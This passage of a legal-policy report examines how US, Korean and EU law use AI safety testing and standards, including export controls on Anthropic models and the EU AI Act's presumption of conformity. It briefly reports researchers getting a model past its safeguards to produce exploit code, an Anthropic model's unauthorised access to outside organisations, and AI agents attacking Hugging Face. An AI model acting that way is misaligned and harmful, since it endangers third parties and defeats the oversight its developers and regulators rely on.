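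Another weakness, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. If the agency makes a technical mistake, nobody outside it can catch the error. The think tank proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. Its proposals would keep the benchmarks classified and leave the final decision with the government.

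Because the framework is secret, it also can't serve the same legal purposes as NIST's published documents. A legislature can't sensibly require developers to consider a document that most of them can't read, and a jury can't compare a company's tests with it. Illinois lets qualifying federal standards replace parts of its own frontier AI law, but state officials would have trouble deciding whether a secret framework was strict enough.

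At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It publicly commits the companies to more than the June order does, but it doesn't make the government's tests compulsory.

### Whether voluntary testing is really voluntary

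Critics disagreed about the order from the first day. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Lennett reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order's voluntarism a "fiction". The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary framework with wide participation could become a standard of care, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

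A government could make testing compulsory in practice by refusing to buy untested models. There is little evidence that this has happened. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. NIST says it will support evaluations when the government buys AI for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI tools. But the agreement doesn't bind suppliers. Even if agencies refused to buy models that CAISI hadn't tested, developers could still sell them to other customers.

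Informal pressure is easier to document. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others were already doing. A public request like this is not an order, but it is more worrying for a company if the government can punish a refusal in some other way.

The export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic that month made this threat credible. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, to defend their systems. The government then learned of the report by the Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

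On 12 June the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs an export licence. The letter covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department allowed a group of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls.

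Anthropic argued that the danger was minor because all the other models it tested, including some of its own weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

The legal basis for the controls is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it couldn't already. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department could reply that a foreign company can train a copy of the model on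 enough of those answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the letter and that no review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). So a single department could take a model off the market worldwide in an evening, on a legal theory no court had tested.

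This case only partly supports the claim that voluntary testing is compulsory. Anthropic had already let the government test its safeguards before launch, so Commerce wasn't punishing it for refusing to be tested. But cooperating didn't protect Anthropic either. A developer might conclude that cooperation has little point, since a good result from one part of the government doesn't bind another.

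The terms for lifting the controls are stronger evidence. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments. Anthropic can still legally refuse a test under Executive Order 14409, but it would risk another shutdown.

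OpenAI's case is less clear. That same month it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. OpenAI may have agreed willingly, hoping for a quick wider release, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. For the largest American developers, a government request now carries some of the force of an order without an order's protections, such as published criteria, stated reasons and a right of appeal.

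### South Korea and the international network

South Korea has gone further than the United States or Britain in writing its institute into law. It opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics and telecommunications research laboratory. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, authorises the science minister to operate such an institute. The institute studies AI risks, develops ways to evaluate them and works on standards.

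| | CAISI | UK AISI | South Korea's institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, part of the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | A state-funded research laboratory |
| Origin | Government decision, 2023 | Government decision, 2023 | Government decision, 2024; in statute since 2026 |
| Power to demand a model | None | None | None |

A statute makes an institute harder to abolish or rename but doesn't make it a regulator. The Korean Act gives the regulatory powers to the science minister. Developers whose models exceed a threshold of training computation must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the minister. The minister can investigate and order corrections, and a company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a frontier developer. Still, the institute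 can inform an official with the power to act, whereas CAISI has no regulator to inform.

The American institute launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. Its members now come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists practices for testing models that the members agree on and questions they haven't settled. The list doesn't bind developers or the members. It could still matter to legislators, because a practice that ten governments' experts endorse is much easier to identify than an "industry-consensus best practice".

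### Whether a regulator would lose developers' trust

Supporters of H.R. 9363's limits can argue that developers cooperate with CAISI because it can't punish them. A company that gives testers its unreleased model, explains how its safeguards work and admits where they are weak is handing over material a prosecutor would want. If the same office could impose fines, the company's lawyers would probably tell staff to answer only the questions they were asked. Senator Budd wrote that CAISI's experts had become a "trusted resource" for developers.

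American aviation has long separated the two roles for this reason. Since 1976, pilots have reported their own mistakes and near misses to a system run by NASA instead of to the aviation regulator. NASA removes the pilots' names, and the regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish them. Pilots would presumably report much less if they had to report directly to the regulator, which can take away their licences.

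Airlines can't decline an inspection by the aviation regulator, and the American car safety agency doesn't need manufacturers' permission for crash tests because it buys the cars. An AI institute can similarly test open-weight models and products already on sale without the developer's permission, but it can't buy a model that the developer hasn't released. Without a legal right of access, it can test unreleased models only for as long as developers agree, and the least careful developer has the strongest reason to refuse.

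Anthropic, one of the companies whose cooperation is at stake, has asked for binding rules. On the day of the export controls, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After the controls, it offered government testers more access. This suggests that companies can keep cooperating under compulsion, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic had two models offline and badly needed an agreement. A company in that position will promise access but may not tell testers about problems unless asked.

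A law could get most of the benefit of both approaches by making access compulsory and leaving enforcement to a separate regulator. Developers would have to submit their most capable models to the institute for testing, and the institute would pass only certain findings to the regulator, such as evidence that a model had crossed a published danger threshold. Developers' memos and candid conversations with testers would stay confidential. H.R. 9363 would provide confidentiality but not compulsory access, and its limit on using developers' information would make it harder for any regulator to act on what the centre learns.

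## Presumption of conformity in European Union law

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), already regulates frontier AI. Through its AI Office, it can demand information about a powerful model, order changes to the model and fine the developer. The EU also has the most developed system for giving voluntary standards legal effect. Its AI Act of 2024 sets binding requirements in general terms, and private standards bodies write detailed standards for meeting them. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has approved, the authorities must presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers, a rule known as the presumption of conformity.

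The system is much older than the AI Act. According to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman, EU product laws since 1985 have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The law on toys, for example, requires that small parts don't choke young children. A standard gives the size of a test cylinder, and a part that fits inside it is too small.

### How a standard gets its legal effect

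The AI Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these systems help make sensitive decisions, such as whom to hire. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't set an error rate or name a test. A standard can fill that gap once it has gone through these steps:

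1. **Request.** The Commission formally asks the European standards bodies for a standard and sets a deadline. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations, for standards on high-risk AI. It updated the request in 2025 to match the final Act.
2. **Drafting.** A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the standard. Seven Commission officials are registered to observe and advise, but they can't vote. The bodies report to the Commission every six months.
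3. **Adoption.** CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish the standard. Companies can now use it, but it has no special legal effect.
4. **Review.** The Commission checks whether the standard fulfils the request and protects people as well as the Act requires. It practised in February 2025, when about a dozen officials commented on all the drafts.
5. **Listing.** If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The presumption starts here.
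6. **Objection.** The European Parliament or a member state can object to a listed standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the listing.

Following listed standards creates a presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. If the hiring software company follows a listed standard on accuracy, it still has to prove separately that it used suitable training data.

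The company can also ignore the standard without breaking the law, but it then has to describe its own method in its technical documentation and convince the authorities that the method satisfies Article 15. If it follows the standard, the authorities have to show what is wrong with the system, much as an American state has to overcome a rebuttable presumption. Following the standard doesn't protect the company completely, because Article 82 lets the authorities make a developer address the risk from a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people.

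Some developers that don't apply a standard must also pay for an outside assessment. A company that sells facial recognition software can generally assess its own system if it has fully applied the listed standards, but otherwise it needs an outside body to do so. Makers of regulated products face a similar rule under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. Where product law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying standards, the manufacturer can do so only if it has also applied standards, or the Commission's own specifications, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

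### Common specifications

If the standards bodies fail to produce a suitable standard, the Commission can write its own technical document, known as "common specifications". The European Commission's *Article 41* page sets out the conditions. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and the bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, failed to follow the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no listed standard on the subject, and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. That last condition is hard to meet while the standards bodies say they have nearly finished.

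Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a listed standard, but a developer that departs from them must "duly justify" that its own solution is at least as good. NIST's draft on misuse, AI 800-1, suggests a similar but voluntary justification. If the Commission later lists a CEN and CENELEC standard on the same subject, it must repeal its common specifications.

### One listed standard by late 2026

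CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) then announced what it called exceptional measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The two bodies aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

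The first standard, EN 18286, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and listed on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission took three months to list a standard it had requested more than three years earlier. Most of the delay came from drafting, although the Commission also reviewed drafts during that time. The Parliament's researchers found that all the other standards were still in development in October.

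EN 18286 sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records a company uses to keep its AI systems in line with the Act. It is a process standard, like ISO/IEC 42001, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The hiring software company can use the standard to show that it is properly organised, but not that its rankings are accurate.

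The wording of the Act leaves some doubt about whether EN 18286 can give a presumption of conformity. Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. A court would probably give this objection little weight, because the July amendment to Article 40 refers to a presumption of conformity with both sections.

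The missing standards also delayed the law's high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring. It postponed the rules for regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

A developer can prove compliance without any standard, so the EU was not legally required to wait for the standards. But the legislature concluded that the missing standards, together with the late creation of national authorities, had made compliance more expensive than expected. Two private bodies therefore helped to postpone a binding law by finishing their voluntary standards late.

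### The Court of Justice on harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is one that CEN or CENELEC writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The EU's highest court has ruled that these standards are part of EU law, even though private bodies write them and nobody has to follow them.

That ruling came from a dispute over crushed stone that James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, bought from Irish Asphalt and used to build a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings. The builder sued, and the parties disagreed about a harmonised standard for this kind of stone. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had jurisdiction to interpret the standard.

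In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could interpret harmonised standards. A harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, because the standard then has legal effects and the Commission has requested and supervised it. If a Polish authority and a Spanish developer disagree about a clause in EN 18286, a national court can therefore ask the Court of Justice what the clause means. In the United States, a state court interpreting NIST's Generative AI Profile under Texas law can't get a ruling that binds the courts of other states.

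The Court also held that the standard didn't bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the supplier had broken its contract. A hospital that buys a faulty diagnostic system could similarly win a contract claim against a developer that had followed every listed standard. Like the Texas defence, the presumption mainly helps developers against public authorities.

Standards bodies sell harmonised standards, even though *James Elliott* held that these standards are part of EU law. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four of them, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to read the law that affects them.

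The Court decided that the Commission couldn't refuse these requests. It didn't abolish copyright in standards or order anyone to put them all online for free. Someone who was turned down for a job by an AI system can use the ruling to ask for the standard the system's developer followed, but a small developer may still find it quicker to buy a copy.

The Commission accepts that *James Elliott* makes it responsible for "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies. Since the ruling, it has moved its lists of standards from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section. It can advise the drafters of a standard and reject their work, but it can't rewrite the text, and it maintains that it has no power to interfere with the technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements.

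The Commission's review still seems to be more than a formality. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a European Ombudsman decision of 25 November, found that the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. It found no maladministration but urged more openness. Only one AI standard has been listed, so it is too early to know whether the Commission would reject a poor one that companies urgently needed.

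### General-purpose models

Frontier models come under a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI models and has applied since August 2025. Under Article 53, the developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer has to:

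- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, and try to break its safeguards;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 lets the EU's AI Office judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, a power that California's disclosure law does not give the state. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, would have given New York a similar power.

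But "adequate" and "state of the art" are nearly as vague as anything in NIST's framework, so developers need a document that explains them. Article 40 provides for harmonised standards on these duties too. According to the Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. As a result, no frontier developer can get a presumption of conformity for its models. The Commission can't write common specifications instead, because Article 41 requires it to have requested a standard first.

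### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills this gap. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage such codes, and independent experts drafted this one with comments from developers, researchers and civil society groups. The final version came out on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the obligations in Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security covers those in Article 55.

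Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

A developer that signs the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Office then mainly checks whether the developer follows it. The Commission must consider commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine. A developer that doesn't sign still has all the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and must show that it meets them by adequate alternative means.

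| Document | Author | Advantage of following it | What a developer must show if it doesn't follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity, once listed | That it meets the Act's requirements in another way |
| Common specification | The Commission | Presumption of conformity | That its own solution is at least equivalent |
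| Code of Practice | Independent experts | Accepted way to demonstrate compliance, but no presumption | That it complies by adequate alternative means |

The Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, but the Parliament's researchers point out that only standards give a presumption of conformity. The July 2026 regulation confirms the researchers' view. Its recitals describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", and it removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. In theory, the Commission could therefore fine a developer that had followed the whole Code, though this would be awkward because the Commission found the Code adequate in August 2025.

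Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a Safety and Security Framework, much like the frontier AI framework that California requires, and gives it to the AI Office. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable but must justify its criteria. The chapter also specifies some of how the developer must assess risk. Unlike SB 53, for example, it normally requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for cases such as a model that is about as safe as one already assessed.

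The Code mostly refers to outside standards in general terms. It distinguishes best practice, meaning the methods that developers of these models accept as the most effective, from the state of the art, which goes further and includes research the developers haven't adopted. The state of the art is a better test because methods the industry accepts can still be poor, which is also a problem with California's "industry-consensus best practices". On security, the chapter lists specific measures but lets developers replace them with others that achieve the same objectives.

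An official body can also publish its reading of the Code's vague passages. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. The commitment requires developers to assign four roles (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and to give the people in those roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. The report interprets the text as a lawyer would a statute and compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with a checklist, which an AI Office inspector could use more easily than a general instruction to manage risk well.

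### What the AI Office has enforced

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, far above California's maximum for a violation of SB 53. Under Article 92, the Commission can also demand access to a model for testing, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI can do.

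The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. More than thirty companies received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The questions covered safety, copyright and transparency.

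Mätzler reads the requests as showing that the AI Office expects developers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The second option goes beyond the law, which requires developers that haven't signed to comply with the Act but not with the Code's chapters. If the office compares every developer with the Code, the Code will work much like a standard even for companies that rejected it.

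The most serious requests so far went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of Euronews reporting, links the requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. A month earlier, a Commission spokesperson had warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

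Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the duties on general-purpose models apply to developers that put a model on the EU market, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face allegedly ran on experimental OpenAI models. The AI Office could argue that testing is part of how a developer manages the risks of models it later sells. Neither side could rely on a listed standard, because none exists for general-purpose models.

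### What American state laws lack

The EU's procedure settles matters that American state laws leave to developers and courts. The request sets out which subjects need a standard and when it is due. A public authority can reject a weak text at the review stage, and the list in the Official Journal specifies exactly which edition counts. The closest American equivalents are the clauses that let California, New York and Illinois accept federal documents in place of some of their own rules.

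Nearly three and a half years passed between the Commission's first request and its first listing, more than twice as long as NIST took to write the AI RMF. The comparison is slightly unfair because the European committee has to write requirements that an authority can apply, while NIST could leave choices to its readers. The Commission also made its first request more than a year before the Act was final, so the committee spent part of that time writing standards for a text that was still changing.

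For frontier models, the wait could be much longer. If the Commission requested standards in January 2027 and the first one took as long as EN 18286, it would appear in the Official Journal around mid-2030. Until then, developers will have to rely on the Code of Practice, which took about ten months to draft.

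## Who controls a standard once the law relies on it

The EU's Official Journal lists one dated edition of each standard, so CEN and CENELEC can't change the law's effect by publishing a new edition. American state laws often cite NIST documents without specifying an edition. NIST may then be able to change what a statute requires by revising the document, and the White House may be able to do so by instructing NIST.

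### Static and dynamic references

A static reference means one dated edition of a document, and a dynamic reference means whichever edition is current. Suppose that in May 2024, when version 1.0 is the only edition of the AI RMF, a state orders developers to implement every subcategory of it. Subcategory GOVERN 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about AI risk, and gives demographics and expertise as examples of diversity. Suppose also that in March 2027 NIST publishes version 1.1, which drops GOVERN 3.1 and adds an outcome on testing AI agents. A developer then disbands its diverse team and doesn't test its agents.

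| Wording of the 2024 law | Edition that applies in April 2027 | No diverse team | No tests of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI RMF 1.0 (January 2023)" | 1.0 | Breach | No breach |
| "The latest version of the AI RMF" | 1.1 | No breach | Breach |
| "The AI RMF" | Probably 1.0 | Probably a breach | Probably no breach |
| "AI RMF 1.0, or a later edition that the state designates" | 1.0, until the state designates 1.1 | Breach | No breach |

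The third wording is uncertain because the legislature didn't say which edition it meant. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), the California Supreme Court held that a reference to a specific law normally means that law as it stood when the reference was enacted, while a reference to a general body of law includes later changes. Courts developed this rule for statutes that cite other statutes, but they would probably apply similar reasoning here. "The AI RMF" is one specific document, so a reference to it probably means the edition that existed when the law was enacted. SB 1047's phrase, "applicable guidance from NIST", looks more like a reference to a general body of guidance and would probably include new editions.

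With a static reference, developers know exactly what to follow, but the reference gets out of date. It can even stay in force after the standard is withdrawn, as with Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which defence contractors still have to meet although NIST has withdrawn it. A dynamic reference stays current, but a developer could fall into breach on the day NIST publishes a new edition. Legislators can prevent this by giving developers, say, six months to adapt, but developers could then ignore an urgent new safeguard during that time.

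As a compromise, a state could automatically accept minor revisions to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) and review major ones. The version numbers distinguish the two, since the first number changes only with major revisions, and minor revisions become 1.1, 1.2 and so on. But NIST decides which revisions are minor, and it might classify the removal of a politically sensitive topic as minor.

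If a law requires developers to follow "NIST's guidance on misuse", they can't tell whether the second draft of AI 800-1 counts, because NIST hasn't finalized it. The legislature can specify "final" guidance and name an official to write interim rules if NIST hasn't published it by a certain date. But the official needs staff who can write such rules, and legislatures often cite NIST because the state has no such staff.

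The names of documents and their publishers change. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, which has since changed its name twice. NIST published its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems as AI 100-2, but numbered the November 2026 draft SP 2400-102. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that President Trump's order replacing "AI" with "SI" in federal documents exempts old rules, contracts and grants. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey expects that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, because state laws and contracts may keep using "AI".

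If NIST published its revision of the AI RMF as the "SI Risk Management Framework", a court would probably treat it as the latest version. A legislature could remove the doubt by adding "or any successor document", as President Trump did in his 2017 cybersecurity order. But this wording would also cover a successor with very different contents.

### The Action Plan and the AI RMF

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. The plan also says the federal government should "not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws", as IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports. Yet when NIST revises the framework, any state law that cites the latest version would change too, without a vote in the state legislature.

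More than 16 months later, NIST has not published the revised framework. In slides dated 27 March, NIST (2026) listed it under "Looking Ahead", among resources meant "to advance Administration priorities". NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still described the revision as in progress after NIST announced a profile for critical infrastructure in April. The executive summary of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still discusses sustainability and social responsibility.

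The clearest target in version 1.0 is GOVERN 3, the category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST might also remove MEASURE 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of training and managing models, although its text doesn't mention climate change. The Generative AI Profile has a section on "information integrity", which covers misinformation. The plan doesn't mention the profile, but NIST may want the two documents to match. Any change to the profile would matter in Texas, because one of the defences in TRAIGA depends on its most recent version.

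None of these changes would directly affect tests for catastrophic risk, such as whether a model helps with nerve agents. For safety law, it matters more that the president can order changes to a document that state laws rely on. A future president could remove the material on security or restore the diversity outcomes.

Congress has set some limits on NIST's control of the framework. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST to develop it with public and private organisations and to update it periodically. The Act also requires common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including safety, security, fairness and bias, so NIST would have trouble justifying a framework that left out bias altogether. But the Act doesn't require public comment on each revision, and a state or developer probably couldn't get a court to restore a deleted subcategory.

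A state can protect itself by citing version 1.0 and its date. It would then keep GOVERN 3.1 but miss any improvements in the new edition, such as better advice on AI agents.

### Delegating the power to make law

Courts sometimes strike down dynamic references because the legislature has given away its own power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court considered an act that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners agree on maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court held that Congress couldn't let private parties regulate others whose interests might conflict with their own.

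Private bodies may still help if a public authority has the final say. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a system in which a private company calculates how much telephone companies must pay into a fund, because the private company only advises the federal regulator. A federal agency can therefore safely adopt one edition of a private AI standard after examining it.

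State legislatures have to follow their own constitutions, and some state courts are stricter. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down a 1996 provision that required doctors to assess injured workers under the "most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association (AMA). The fourth edition was current when the law passed, but a doctor assessed Mary Ann Protz under the sixth, and the result reduced her benefits from total to partial disability. The court struck down the provision because the AMA, a private body, could have rewritten the formula in any way it liked without review by any state official.

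Pennsylvania's legislature responded in 2018 by naming the sixth edition of the AMA's guide, in its second printing of April 2009. That solved the constitutional problem, but a law that names a fixed edition usually falls behind later updates. The AMA has updated the guide several times since 2021, and the statute still refers to the 2009 printing.

NIST is a public body, but it is a federal one, so a state that writes NIST's standards into law doesn't control them. In *Darweger v. Staats* (1935), New York's highest court struck down a state law that made federal industry codes binding in New York, partly because it would have adopted codes that federal officials hadn't yet written. New Yorkers later amended their constitution so that the state's income tax could follow federal definitions as they changed. The amendment covers only taxes, so a New York law that required developers to follow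 all future editions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework would be open to challenge.

The risk depends on what the law requires. In *Johnson v. U.S. Food Service* (2021), the Kansas Supreme Court upheld a statute that cited the sixth edition of the AMA's impairment guides, because it read the guides as a starting point for medical judgement and not as a binding formula. By that reasoning, a law that requires developers to consider NIST's latest guidance is fairly safe, because the developer still makes the decision.

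The Texas defence should also survive a challenge over private delegation, because TRAIGA names a federal agency's document and doesn't require anyone to follow it. The Texas Supreme Court scrutinises delegation to private bodies closely. In 1997 it struck down a programme in which a foundation of cotton growers charged other growers for exterminating boll weevils. It asked whether the state reviewed the private body's decisions and whether that body had a financial interest in them.

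The strongest remedy is to have a state official designate each new edition before it takes effect under state law, as California does for federal documents that replace its incident-reporting rules. The official needs enough expertise to judge the new edition and may be slow, so developers might spend a year following an old edition that everyone agrees is worse.

### When a reference is too vague

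Constitutional due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. The leading case, *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), is unusually similar to the dispute over "industry best practices". Oklahoma required contractors on public works to pay at least "the current rate of per diem wages in the locality". Contractors in the same area paid different wages, and nobody could tell how large a "locality" was. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement, which carried criminal penalties, because people would have had to guess at its meaning.

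A duty to implement "industry best practices" is also vague when developers' practices differ. The first version of SB 1047, with its heavy penalties, would have invited a vagueness challenge. However, in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed more vagueness in business regulation than in other laws, especially when the penalties are civil. Companies can take legal advice and ask the regulator what a rule means.

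Federal workplace safety rules show that a general reference can survive. Since 1992, operators of plants with highly hazardous chemicals have had to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". Decades of published codes give that phrase a fairly settled meaning in chemical engineering. Frontier AI developers have few finished documents of this kind, so a judge would find it much harder to identify which practices they generally accept.

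SB 53 mostly avoids the problem because a developer only has to describe its approach to best practices. A court is unlikely to strike down a vague legal defence, because it punishes nobody, but a company can't rely on it with much confidence.

Legislators often add "or an equivalent framework" so that companies aren't tied to one document. This lets a developer use ISO/IEC 42001 if NIST's framework becomes outdated or politically controversial. But a company may not learn whether its chosen framework is equivalent until a court decides. An official list of accepted documents would settle this in advance, if someone kept it up to date.

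### Guidance used as a rule

A federal agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before it makes a binding rule. Guidance is exempt, as the Supreme Court confirmed for interpretive rules in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), so agencies can be tempted to issue guidance and then treat it as binding.

The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a document it called guidance on how often factories should monitor their air pollution, but officials insisted that states follow it when issuing permits. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court set the document aside because the agency had in practice made a rule without public notice and comment.

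This objection usually applies to the agency that uses NIST's AI guidance, since NIST doesn't enforce the guidance itself. In a 2015 memo, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, told its inspectors how to apply private engineering codes under the rule on good engineering practices. Trade associations sued, arguing that OSHA had changed the rule without public comment, and OSHA replaced the memo in 2016. An agency that told its inspectors to treat every NIST recommendation as a requirement could expect a similar suit.

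California has its own ban on "underground regulations", which are rules an agency applies without following the required procedure. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the state's Supreme Court voided a labour agency's written policy on overtime for maritime workers on this ground. The employers still lost, because the court interpreted the wage rules itself and reached the same result as the agency. If a state office began rejecting frontier AI frameworks that ignored AI 800-1, a developer could challenge that policy as an underground regulation. The attorney general could still cite AI 800-1 as evidence in a lawsuit, because a judge would decide how much weight to give it.

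An agency can avoid the problem by adopting the guidance through a formal rule, which may take a year or more. Or it can present the guidance as one acceptable way to comply and consider other methods fairly. This is quicker, but it leaves developers less certain about which other methods the agency will accept.

A dynamic reference in a statute bypasses these procedures. If a state makes the latest AI RMF compulsory, NIST could change developers' legal duties without the notice-and-comment process that a regulator would have to follow. NIST asked for public comments on version 1.0, but mainly as a matter of policy, and it could skip this step for the next edition. A legislature could accept only editions that had gone through public comment, but this would exclude an urgent security update issued without it.

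### Standards the public has to buy

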